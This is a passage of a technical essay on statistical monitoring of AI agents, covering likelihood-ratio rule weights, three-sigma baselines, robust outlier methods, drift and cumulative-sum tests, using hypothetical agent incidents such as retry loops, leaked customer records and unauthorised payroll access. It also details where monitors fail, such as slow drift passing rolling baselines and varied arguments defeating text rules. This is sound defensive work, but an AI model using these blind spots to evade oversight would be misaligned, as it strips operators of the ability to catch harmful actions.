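Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says that a regression needs 15 or 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights on new data. The grades study had 9 per variable (90 students, 10 variables), while the patient study, where the fitted weights did better, had about 78 (861 patients, 11 variables).

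Dawes gave his variables equal weights only after dividing each by its standard deviation to put them on a common scale. His result therefore doesn't justify giving every rule one point, as people sometimes assume. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf* does something similar by giving 1.0 to any ordinary test without an assigned score. A rule that fires in one run in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, while one that fires in a quarter of runs has a standard deviation of about 0.43. Equal weights in Dawes's sense would make a hit on the rare rule count about 43 times as much. His result also depends on choosing good variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome.

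There is a principled way to set the points. Take the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed runs, 20 of them bad (harmful or failed) and 980 good, and suppose that a rule fired in 8 of the bad runs, or 40%, and in 20 of the good ones, or about 2%. A hit is then about 20 times likelier in a bad run than in a good one, and this number is the rule's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a hit multiplies the odds that a run is bad by the likelihood ratio:

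odds after the hit = odds before the hit × P(hit | bad) / P(hit | good)

If several rules fire independently, each hit multiplies the odds by its own ratio. A rule set adds instead of multiplying, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

where LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first rule that fired, and so on. The right weight for a rule is therefore the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

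wᵢ = log [P(hit on rule i | bad) / P(hit on rule i | good)]

With natural logarithms, a ratio of 20 gives a weight of 3.0 and a ratio of 2 gives 0.7. A ratio of 1 gives 0, so a rule that fires equally often in good and bad runs should add no points, even if it sounds alarming. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, so a hit is a sign of good behaviour. Apache SpamAssassin also allows negative scores for its tests.

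When a rule doesn't fire, that is also evidence about the run. The rule in the example doesn't fire in 60% of bad runs and 98% of good ones, a ratio of 0.61, so a run in which it doesn't fire should lose 0.5 points. Many rule sets ignore this, which matters little when a rule seldom fires even in bad runs.

These weights measure how strongly a hit suggests that something is wrong, whereas the severity scores in CRS and *FinHarness* measure how bad it would be. These can differ a lot. For example, three hundred identical calls are almost conclusive evidence of a minor mistake, while an email to an unknown address is weak evidence of a possibly serious leak. I think it is cleaner to keep the two separate by using likelihood ratios for the score and a lower alert threshold for more serious harms.

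Splunk's documentation on entity risk scoring describes a rough version of this idea, in which a detection with many true positives relative to false ones gets a higher multiplier than one that fires broadly. It is difficult to collect enough bad runs to estimate the ratio reliably. If the rule in the example had fired in 5 of the 20 bad runs instead of 8, its ratio would have been 12 instead of 20.

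### When rules overlap

The derivation depends on the rules firing independently, and this assumption matters far more than the exact weights. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad and a run meets three rules, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds that the run is bad start at 1 to 9,999. If the rules are independent, the three hits multiply those odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, giving 8,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 44%.

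Suppose instead that the three rules always fire together, perhaps because they match the same phrase in three ways. Once one has fired, the other two add no information, so the odds of a real problem are 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. The rule set gives both runs the same score, but nearly half of the alerts would be real problems with independent rules, compared with about one in 500 with overlapping ones.

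The sum requires the rules to be independent among good runs and, separately, among bad runs. They don't have to be independent across all runs, and useful rules will tend to fire together because they all fire in bad runs. An operator can check independence among good runs without finding any bad ones, by counting how often two rules fire together in ordinary work. If each fires in 2% of good runs, independence predicts that both will fire in 0.04%. If both actually fire in 1.5%, the rules largely duplicate each other.

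Case A counts one fact twice. A loop of several hundred identical calls within an hour will always break both the 100-call limit and the repeat rule, which together give it 60 points. If the operator merged the two rules into one worth 30, the detector would miss the loop. It would be better to give the repeat rule 60 points, since that one sign is enough. Case B's two rules overlap less, because the agent can write to a new address without including a customer's record, or send a record to the customer it belongs to.

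One remedy is to take the highest score in a group of related rules instead of adding the scores. The monitor from Jia and colleagues does this for its five checks on a tool call. Another remedy is to fit all the weights together, so that each rule's weight reflects only what it adds to the others.

Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, tried this on the SQL-injection rules in CRS. They trained statistical models on 40,000 database queries, half of them attacks, and tested them on another 10,000. For each version they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless queries, then measured how many attacks it caught:

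| Rules switched on | Default severity scores | Fitted weights (logistic regression) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 20 rules of the default setting | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| All the rules | 68.6% | 99.4% |

With the default scores, switching on more rules made detection worse. Harmless queries scored higher, so the threshold had to rise and more attacks fell below it. With fitted weights, the extra rules improved detection. One version of the model gave 18 rules a weight of zero without losing accuracy, and some rules received negative weights. Fitting made no difference with only 20 rules, presumably because the missed attacks matched none of them and so scored zero whatever the weights. Case E also matches no rules, so changing the weights cannot raise its score.

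The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable. Half the queries were attacks, all of one well-understood type, and the training and test queries came from the same collection. Few agent operators have 20,000 labelled examples of anything going wrong. Those with a few dozen would probably make better use of their time by setting rough weights and checking carefully for duplicate rules.

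### The case for rules, and the case against

Rules work on the agent's first day, when there is no history to compute a baseline from. The exception is the rule about new addresses, because every address is new at first. The operator should load known customers' addresses before switching that rule on. Rules can also catch a single forbidden act. In Case B, the agent sends one email in an hour with 41 calls, and the detector can flag it without any count being unusual.

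An analyst can also find out why an alert occurred if the detector stores the matches along with the total, because the points come from named rules. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026), from the CRS project, says a significant weakness of the older version was that the final score alone didn't show which groups of rules had contributed to it.

The most serious objection to rules is that they miss whatever nobody thought to list, as in case E. Defenders reply that a rule can instead list what is permitted and trigger an alert for anything else. This works if the operator bases the list on what the job requires. A list based on the agent's existing permissions would include the payroll tool, since the agent has had access to it all along. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* recommends combining built-in rules for known attacks with custom rules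 for departures from the organisation's normal patterns, such as an agent reading a data source it has never queried before. A custom rule like that would catch case E, but it depends on a record of past behaviour and is already partly a baseline.

Rules also need upkeep as tools and attribute names change. Microsoft rates the effort of custom rules as medium, because someone has to write the queries, define normal behaviour and adjust the thresholds against real data. It argues that this work is necessary because generic templates can't account for which agents an organisation runs or what data they use. An operator can automatically find rules that have stopped working by replaying an artificial trace for each rule and checking that the rule still fires.

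Finally, rules that match text are brittle. If each retry in case A included a new timestamp in its arguments, the calls would no longer be identical, and the score would drop from 60 to 30. Patterns also match harmless text. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 patterns on artificial coding runs, and they flagged 86% of the rogue runs and 78% of the clean ones. Defenders of rules answer that rules should describe what a call does, whatever its wording. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that retries after being blocked. Its monitor reduces each call to a capability and a target, such as deleting a file of passwords, and compares it with the actions already blocked in that session, so a retry with different arguments or another tool can still match. When the monitor can't determine whether two calls through different tools amount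 to the same action, it passes the question to a language model.

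## When does a three-sigma test mean what it says?

A statistical baseline needs no list of warning signs. The operator takes past values of some measure, such as the support agent's tool calls in the busiest hour of each day, and reduces them to two numbers. The first is the mean, the sum of the n past values divided by n:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The second is the standard deviation:

s = √{[(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1)}

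When a new value x arrives, the detector computes its z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − x̄) / s

A three-sigma test issues an alert when z is above 3 or below −3 (sigma, σ, is the usual symbol for a standard deviation). The support agent's counts have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, so the test issues an alert above 40 + 3 × 8 = 64 calls or below 40 − 3 × 8 = 16.

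| Case | Calls in the busiest hour | z | Alert? | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A: retry loop | 300 | 32.5 | yes | right |
| B: emailed record | 41 | 0.125 | no | miss |
| D: quarter-end surge | 90 | 6.25 | yes | false positive |
| E: payroll files | 42 | 0.25 | no | miss |

Changing the limit wouldn't help with cases B and E. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a limit low enough to catch case B would also flag about 45% of ordinary days. Case D triggers an alert because 90 calls is unusual for this agent, and the test measures only how unusual a count is. Case C changes from day to day and has no single z-score, so it needs tests that add up evidence over time.

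The lower limit is also useful. A day with no calls has a z-score of −5, which could mean that the agent has stopped working or that its telemetry has stopped arriving.

### Why three?

The three-sigma limit comes from factory inspection. Around 1920, Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, found that adjusting a manufacturing process after every deviation could make the output more variable. The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart how to tell when a process needed correcting, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). In 1924 he devised the control chart, which plots measurements in time order with a line at the mean and a limit on either side. Engineers look for a cause when a point falls outside the limits.

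In *Economic Control of Quality* (1931), Shewhart argues that the limits must have an empirical basis, and he didn't derive the three from the bell curve. Limits that are too narrow send engineers looking for trouble that doesn't exist, while limits that are too wide let real trouble pass. Experience indicated that three standard deviations was an acceptable economic compromise. He thought the best value might differ between measures, but he wanted one value acceptable for practically all of them.

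That compromise balanced the costs of a telephone factory. An agent's operator has to weigh an analyst's time against, say, a leaked customer record, and there is no particular reason three sigma should strike the right balance there. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the customary risk of about two false signals in a thousand as "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to whoever bears the risk.

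### How many harmless values cross the limits?

If the values follow a normal distribution and the operator knows its true mean and standard deviation, 0.27% of the values fall outside the three-sigma limits, half above and half below. An operator who tests one value a day would get a false positive about once a year. False positives become more frequent when a detector tests many measures at once.

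The normal distribution was a better assumption for Shewhart than it is for most agent telemetry. His charts often plotted averages of small groups of measurements, and he notes that averages of as few as four are approximately normal however the individual measurements are distributed. The support agent's daily figure is the highest of 24 hourly counts, and a maximum tends to have a longer tail above its mean than below. Even if the 24 counts were independent and all followed the same normal distribution, the daily maximum would exceed its own three-sigma upper limit on about 0.6% of days, compared with 0.135% for a normally distributed figure.

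Without any assumption about the distribution, there is still a ceiling. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the average squared distance from the mean. A value three standard deviations away has a squared distance of nine times the variance, so at most one value in nine can be that far out, or the average would be too large. This is Chebyshev's inequality for three sigma:

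P(|x − μ| ≥ 3σ) ≤ 1/9 ≈ 11.1%

where μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation. The ceiling is attainable. Suppose the agent's busiest hour has 40 calls on 16 days out of 18, 16 calls on one day and 64 on the other. The mean is 40, the standard deviation is 8, and one day in nine lies exactly on a limit.

Real measures rarely look like that. More often the distribution has a single peak, with values becoming steadily less common on either side. A single-peaked distribution can't pile up values at the limit, because every value between the peak and the limit has to be at least as common. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, proves that this lowers the ceiling to 4/9 of Chebyshev's:

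P(|x − μ| ≥ 3σ) ≤ 4/81 ≈ 4.9%

In the worst case, which is again rather odd, the busiest hour would have almost exactly 40 calls on 85% of days, and on the other 15% any count from 4 to 76 would be equally likely.

Common distributions are usually well below this limit. Among the examples that *Improving on Chebyshev's inequality* (Cook, 2016) compares, the highest share of values beyond three standard deviations is 1/64, or 1.6%. It comes from a limiting case of the Pareto distribution, a common model for data with a few very large values.

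For an operator who tests 1,000 harmless runs a day, a three-sigma test could produce about 3 false positives a day if the measure is normally distributed, up to 49 if its distribution has a single peak, and up to 111 if the distribution's shape is unknown. These figures assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. They also cover only harmless runs, so a low false positive rate is no evidence that the test would detect a bad run.

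### Skewed measures

Token counts can't fall below zero but can become very large, so their distribution usually has a long right tail. A common model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Suppose an agent's median run uses 50,000 tokens and the natural logarithm of its token count has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of runs then use between 18,000 and 136,000 tokens, which seems plausible given how much repeated runs of the same task can vary.

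The mean of this distribution is about 82,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 108,000, so the upper limit is about 407,000. About 1.8% of harmless runs exceed it, 13 times the 0.135% expected under a normal distribution. The lower limit is minus 242,000 tokens, so the test can never flag a run for using too few, even if the agent gave up immediately.

More skew can also produce fewer alerts. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only about 0.5% of runs exceed the limit, because the largest runs raise the limit to 170 times the median. An agent that typically uses 50,000 tokens could use 8 million without an alert.

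Statisticians knew about this problem early on. In 1935, the British Standards Institution adopted Shewhart's charts but replaced his three-sigma limits with ones that a stable process would cross with a probability of 0.001 on each side. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart kept his own limits because they had balanced the two kinds of error well in his experience and didn't require assuming a particular distribution. A 1996 Quality Digest article claims that non-normal data doesn't affect three-sigma limits. This is too strong if it refers to the false positive rate, which is 13 times as high in the lognormal example as in the normal one. The claim is easier to defend if it means that the limits remain useful. A test that flags 1.8% of harmless values may work well for one chart in a factory, where an engineer investigates each signal, but much less well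 for an agent with 10,000 runs a day.

### Rare events

The test does worse on rare events. The simplest model for them is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. In an example from NIST, the mean count is 0.8, so the upper limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8 = 3.48. The chance of exceeding that limit, which takes four or more events, is 0.9%, several times the nominal risk.

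Suppose an agent deletes a file once every hundred hours on average. The mean is 0.01 per hour, the standard deviation is √0.01 = 0.1 and the upper limit is 0.31, so a single deletion triggers an alert. Its z-score of 9.9 would be practically impossible in a normal distribution, but here it occurs about once every four days. The rate of false positives is even higher for slightly more common events. With a mean of 0.09 per hour, one event still exceeds the limit, and 8.6% of hours contain at least one. This is above the 4.9% ceiling because that ceiling applies to continuous measures, not whole-number counts.

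For case E, the operator could count payroll calls instead of all calls. The agent has never made any, so the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and computing the z-score would require dividing by zero. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2025) uses a common workaround in a three-sigma test of power-grid measurements, replacing any standard deviation below a small constant with that constant. One payroll call would then have a z-score of 100 if the constant were 0.01, or 10 if it were 0.1. The alert is useful, but the score depends entirely on the constant, and a rule that flags the first use of any tool would raise the same alert without one.

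### Short histories

A new agent may have only a week of records, so its operator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from seven values. Both estimates could be inaccurate. With seven normal readings, the typical error in the standard deviation is nearly 30%.

The effect on false positives has an exact formula when the readings are normal and independent. The difference between a new value and the estimated mean has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), because the estimate varies as well as the new value. Dividing by the estimated standard deviation instead of the true one turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. The chance that a harmless new value falls outside the limits is therefore

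P(|t| > 3 / √(1 + 1/n))

where t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column below shows how many estimated standard deviations the limits would have to be from the mean to restore the rate of 0.27%.

| Past readings | False positives at three sigma | Distance needed for 0.27% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 3.1% | 5.2 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 3.1 |

These rates are averages over all the histories an agent might have. If the first week is unusually quiet, the limits will be too narrow, and the operator will get more false positives than the table shows until the baseline includes more data. Wider limits reduce false positives but make the test less sensitive. If a week of the support agent's records gave a mean of 40 calls and a standard deviation of 8, setting the limits at 5.2 standard deviations instead of 3 would raise the upper limit from 64 calls to about 82.

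Thirty days of records may also contain less information than 30 independent readings. Busy days tend to follow busy days, and a month that falls between two quarter-ends contains no quarter-end surge.

### A value inside its own baseline

An easy mistake is to compute the mean and standard deviation from a window that includes the value being tested. Suppose the support agent makes exactly 40 calls in its busiest hour on each of nine days, and on the tenth day the retry loop produces 300. The mean of all ten values is 66 and the standard deviation is 82.2, so the z-score for the tenth day is (300 − 66) / 82.2 = 2.85, which is too low to trigger an alert. The z-score would still be 2.85 if the loop had made three million calls.

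Shiffler proved in 1988 that no value in a set of n can have a z-score above (n − 1)/√n. The proof needs only the definitions. Let d be the distance of the extreme value from the mean. The deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all of them are equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and that sum is d²/(n − 1). Therefore:

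(n − 1)s² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1)

Rearranging gives d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

When a reading is included in the mean and standard deviation it is tested against, the highest possible score for a set of ten readings is 2.85 sigma, so no reading can reach three sigma. With eleven readings the limit is 3.02, and an alert is possible only if the other ten values are almost identical. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The limit is then √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for ten readings, so a test for values above 3 still can't trigger an alert.

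Two outliers can be even harder to detect, because each one raises the mean and standard deviation used to judge the other. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives an example with ten readings. Eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3, yet the z-scores of those two are only 1.87 and 1.91.

Leaving the new value out of the baseline removes the ceiling. The loop of 300 calls then has a z-score of 32.5 against the support agent's normal history. But if the operator later adds that day to the history, it will affect how every later day is judged. With 29 ordinary days and one loop of 300 calls, the mean rises from 40 to 49 and the standard deviation from 8 to 48, so the upper limit becomes 193. A loop of 150 calls and the harmless surge in case D would now both pass. After three loops in 30 days, the limit is 305, and a fourth loop of 300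 calls raises no alert.

### Baselines that resist outliers

The obvious fix is to remove bad days from the history before computing the limits. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a test for a single outlier in roughly normal data. It uses the same ratio as the z-score but compares it with a critical value that depends on n. For ten readings at the 5% level, the critical value is about 2.29. This is below the ratio's ceiling of 2.85, so the test would detect the loop among nine days of 40 calls.

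NIST describes a generalised version of the test for several possible outliers. It removes the most extreme value, recomputes the ratio and repeats this up to a chosen number of times. In the example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, the first ratio is only 1.91. Removing the 8.3 raises the ratio for the 8.2 to 2.65, above the critical value of about 2.2 for nine readings. The test then counts both values as outliers, even though the first step alone would have found none.

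Deciding what to do with a harmless outlier is difficult. If the operator deletes every quarter-end surge, the baseline will not show that such days are normal, and case D will cause a false positive every quarter. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording every outlier along with its cause, and leaving unexplained ones in the analysis. An operator who follows this advice could exclude the retry loops, since their cause is clear, and keep the surges. This requires investigating each outlier, which is probably worthwhile for a handful of days and impractical for thousands of runs.

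The alternative is to keep every value but use statistics that a few extreme ones can't move far. The median, the middle value when all are in order, can replace the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) can replace the standard deviation. To compute it, take the distance of each value from the median, ignoring the sign, and find the median of these distances. Iglewicz and Hoaglin combine the two in a modified z-score:

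M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The constant in the modified z-score, M = 0.6745(x − median)/MAD, puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, because the median absolute deviation (MAD) of normal data is about 0.6745 standard deviations. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cutoff of 3.5. In their example of ten readings, the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, so the two outliers score about 26 each.

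*Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and Klein, 2013) makes the same recommendation to psychologists, after a survey found that limits at three standard deviations from the mean were still common. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (Leys, 2019) repeats it for single measures and also asks researchers to commit to a way of handling outliers before they analyse the data. This would be good practice for agent baselines too, since an operator who chooses which days to delete after seeing the alerts can remove almost any alert.

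Quality engineers estimate the spread another way, from the differences between neighbouring values. The Quality Digest article argues that variation within small groups of readings is much less sensitive to disturbances than the overall standard deviation. For daily counts, the usual version takes the average absolute difference between consecutive days and divides it by 1.128 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. The table compares the upper limits from all three methods for a hypothetical 30-day history in which ordinary days are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, and the loops of 300 calls fall on non-consecutive days.

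| Loops in the history | Mean and standard deviation | Mean and day-to-day differences | Median and MAD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 1 | 193 | 119 | 69 |
| 3 | 305 | 228 | 73 |

Bad readings distort the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) far less than the mean and standard deviation, and limits based on them stay finite until about half the history is bad. When the data is clean, however, they need more readings for the same precision, which matters for a new agent with one week of records. Shewhart calculated that, for large samples of normally distributed data, the mean of 63 readings detects a shift as well as the median of 100. The MAD is even less efficient and needs about 2.7 times as many normally distributed readings as the standard deviation for the same precision.

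The MAD also fails when more than half the values are identical. If an agent writes to no new recipients on most days, its median and MAD are both 0, so the modified z-score again divides by zero.

On skewed data, an operator who switches to the MAD to reduce false positives could end up with more of them. In the lognormal example with a median of 50,000 tokens, the modified z-score reaches 3.5 at about 205,000 tokens, and 7.9% of harmless runs exceed that, about four times the 1.8% flagged by the ordinary three-sigma test. The long tail inflates the standard deviation, which raises the three-sigma limit so that fewer harmless runs exceed it. The tail has little effect on the MAD, so the resulting limit suits only the middle of the distribution.

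Jones, in *Detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, compared eight methods in simulations of a typical perception experiment. The most accurate used Sn, a robust statistic based on the distances between pairs of readings rather than distances from a central value. It did better than the popular rules based on standard deviations. Agent telemetry may well behave differently from the simulated experiment, so this result is little more than a reason to try Sn on past records.

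### Limits that fit the distribution

For skewed measures such as tokens and durations, the operator can run the three-sigma test on the logarithms. In the lognormal example, this restores the normal distribution's rate of 0.135% on each side. The upper limit becomes 50,000 × e³, or about 1 million tokens, and the lower limit 50,000 / e³, or about 2,500, so the test can now flag a run that ended almost immediately. The operator can also use the median and MAD of the logarithms, which resists outliers and fits the tail better.

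The higher limit is also the main drawback of the log scale. A run that uses 600,000 tokens, 12 times the median, triggered an alert on the original scale but no longer does, because its z-score is now only 2.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tokens cost. Zeros are also a problem because they have no logarithm. Adding 1 to every value avoids the error, but it noticeably changes the shape of the distribution when counts are small.

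For counts, the operator can compute a limit directly from a count model. With a Poisson mean of 0.01 deletions per hour, the chance of at least one deletion in an hour is 1% and the chance of at least two is about 0.005%. A limit set for a false positive rate of at most 0.135% would ignore a single deletion and flag two in the same hour, which would happen by chance about once in 20,000 hours. This fixes the false positives, but if a single deletion could destroy a customer's data, the operator should have a rule for deletions and not rely on their frequency.

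The model also has to match how much the counts vary. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 40 has a standard deviation of 6.3, but the support agent's counts have a standard deviation of 8, presumably because some days bring more customers than others. A Poisson limit for a risk of 0.135% would be about 60 calls. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts with extra variation, about 0.9% of days would exceed 60. Fitting the negative binomial to the agent's mean and standard deviation gives a limit of about 67, so the three-sigma limit of 64 was already close for a count this large.

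An empirical quantile sets the limit without assuming a distribution. The operator chooses a value that only a small share of past readings exceeded, such as the 99th percentile. This works for skewed, lumpy or other irregular measures, as long as future harmless values resemble past ones. But setting a limit that harmless values rarely exceed takes a lot of data. If the next reading and the previous n are all equally likely to be the largest, the chance that the next one exceeds all the others is 1/(n + 1). With 30 daily readings, a limit at the highest past value would therefore have a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Reaching 0.135% takes about 740 readings, which is two years of daily counts, though an agent with thousands of runs a day might produce that many per-run readings in a morning.

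Quantiles in the extreme tail are also sensitive to bad values in the history, since the highest past value could easily come from the last retry loop. John Tukey's boxplot, a standard statistical chart, avoids this by using the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the data. It usually flags any value that lies beyond either quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. This rule raises too many false alarms for automatic alerts. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that 23% of normal samples of 20 readings contain at least one value outside these limits, as do 52% of samples of 100. Doubling the multiplier to 3 reduces these rates to 1.1% and 0.3%, but the rule again assumes that the middle of the data is a good guide to its tails.

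### Separate baselines and similar agents

A baseline can be wrong because it mixes different kinds of work. Iglewicz and Hoaglin mention supposedly random daily samples that consist of separate morning and afternoon samples. The same problem arises when an agent does more than one task. Suppose half of an agent's runs summarise archives, with a mean of 40 file reads and a standard deviation of 8, while the other half reset passwords, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The combined runs have a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 20, so the upper three-sigma limit is about 81 reads.

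A password reset that reads 40 files has a z-score of 1.0 against the combined baseline and 38 against the baseline for password resets. An archive summary that reads 70 files has a z-score of 2.5 against the combined baseline, too low for an alert, and 3.75 against the baseline for archive summaries. Recording the task type separates these runs from normal work better than any change to the multiplier or the distribution would have.

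The operator can divide the history by hour, weekday or season in the same way, but every division leaves fewer readings in each baseline. A separate baseline for each hour of the week requires 168 baselines, and a month of records provides only four or five readings for each. With four normally distributed readings, the three-sigma test flags about 7.5% of harmless values. Case D is even harder because a quarter-end baseline gains only one quarter-end every three months. Testing calls per run is a more practical way to handle the surge, though it would also hide a problem of too many runs.

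Another approach is to compare an agent with similar agents at the same time, which can help when its own history is short or out of date. Suppose the company has four other support agents, and on the last day of the quarter their busiest hours contain 84, 88, 91 and 95 calls. The 90 calls in case D are then ordinary. On a normal day, when the others are near 40, the 300 calls in case A still stand out. A peer baseline for total calls would miss cases B and E, whose counts would look normal in any such group. Comparing which tools the agents use would reveal case E if none of the others opens payroll files.

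Four peers, like four days, give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The program must also leave out the agent under test, because with all five agents in the calculation the highest possible z-score is 1.79, well below the threshold of three. The agents also have to do comparable work. An agent that handles refunds may always make twice as many calls as one that answers questions about delivery, so it would look abnormal every day. Similar agents often share a model, a framework and a set of instructions, so they can fail together. If an update sends all five into a retry loop at once, each will closely match its peers, and only a comparison with their past records will reveal the change.

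## How are slow drift, sequences and many measures tested?

In case C, the calls in the support agent's busiest hour rise by 5 a day, from 40 on day 0 to 190 on day 30. Whether a three-sigma test detects this depends on which past days the operator compares with the new one.

### Rolling and fixed baselines

A rolling baseline uses only recent days, so it adjusts as the agent's work changes. Suppose the operator compares each day's count with the average of the previous seven days. Because the counts rise by 5 calls a day, this average equals the count from four days earlier, and each new count is 4 × 5 = 20 calls above it. With the standard deviation held at 8, the limit is 24 calls above the average, so the test raises no alert all month.

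Recomputing the standard deviation each day makes the test even less sensitive. Seven daily counts that climb by 5 a day have a standard deviation of 10.8 from the climb alone. With the agent's usual variation of 8, the combined standard deviation is √(10.8² + 8²) = 13.4, and the limit moves to 40 calls above the average.

A steeper climb wouldn't help. The distance from the average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the slope, so the slope cancels out. Ignoring the usual variation, which only lowers the score, a steady climb that fills a window of w days has a z-score of

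z = √(3(w + 1)/w)

The score is 1.85 for a seven-day window and 1.76 for a thirty-day window, and it is below 3 for every window of two days or more. A rise of 500 calls a day would score no higher. Robust limits don't solve the problem either, because every day in the window is part of the climb.

Real counts would scatter around the line, so some would cross the limit by chance. With the usual scatter of 8, about a third of daily counts would cross it if the operator held the standard deviation at 8, and about 6% would if the program recomputed it. The scores wouldn't rise as the problem grew, so an analyst could easily dismiss the occasional alert as a busy day.

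A longer window helps for a while. If the operator compares the last 24 hours with the previous 90 days, alerts begin on day 6. They stop on day 29, when the count is 185, because the climb has inflated the 90-day standard deviation too.

A fixed baseline, which the operator computes once from a period of normal work, keeps its limit at 64. It triggers an alert on day 5, when the count is 65, and on every day after that. But legitimate work changes too. If the company adds a product line and the busiest hour settles around 60 calls, about 31% of harmless days will exceed 64 until someone updates the baseline. A seven-day baseline would adapt within a week.

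One compromise is to leave a gap between the window and the day under test, for example by using the week that ended four weeks ago. In case C, this baseline would also trigger an alert on day 5, and the alerts would continue because the new count would stay far above the counts in the old window. The new product line would cause false positives for about a month, which may be acceptable if it gives the operator time to find out why the work increased.

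### Adding up evidence over several days

A three-sigma test ignores how close the previous readings came to the limit. Ten days in a row at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean are much stronger evidence of a change than one such day, but none of them triggers an alert. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, builds it up in steps that amount to this procedure:

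1. Take the mean and standard deviation from a fixed baseline, and set the total C to zero.
2. For each new reading, compute its z-score and subtract an allowance k.
3. Add the result to C. If C falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Issue an alert if C exceeds a limit h.

As a formula, the update is

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The allowance pulls the total down when the readings are normal, and the reset stops a quiet month from cancelling out a later rise. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects decreases. A common choice for k is 0.5. With h at 4.77, the two totals together produce about one false alarm per 370 normal readings, the same as a three-sigma test. For the support agent, this means an allowance of 4 calls and a limit of about 38:

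| Day | Calls | Above the mean | After the allowance | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 55 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| 5 | 65 | 25 | 21 | 55 |

The alert comes on day 5, no earlier than with the fixed three-sigma test, because the calls in case C climb steeply. If they rose by 1 a day instead, the cumulative sum would trigger an alert on day 13 and the three-sigma test on day 25. Bourazas also uses the total to estimate when the trouble began, taking the first reading after the total was last at zero. Here that is day 1, so the analyst knows where to start reading the records.

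The allowance should be half the shift that the operator wants to detect. If readings are normally distributed, a reading is more likely under the new mean than the old one only when it lies above the halfway point between them. The difference z − k is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two means. The test therefore adds up evidence over days as a well-weighted rule set does over rules. Bourazas cites a proof by Moustakides that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of the chosen size faster on average.

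The same reasoning gives allowances for measures that aren't normally distributed. For counts with a Poisson distribution, the allowance is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between their logarithms. If the agent usually writes to one new address a day and the operator wants to detect a rise to two, the program should subtract 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, from each day's count.

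Statisticians compare such tests by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alert. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from a vendor of statistical software, derives the figure of 370 by dividing 1 by 0.27%, the three-sigma test's false-positive rate on normal data. If the mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean. Each reading then has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit, so an alert takes about 44 readings on average. Under the cumulative-sum test, each reading adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, which has to pass 4.77. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* gives an average of 9.93 readings for this. With one reading a day, the operator would learn of the change after about ten days instead of about six weeks.

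The exponentially weighted moving average is an alternative with a similar memory. The program keeps a smoothed value E and updates it with each reading x:

E = λx + (1 − λ) × previous E

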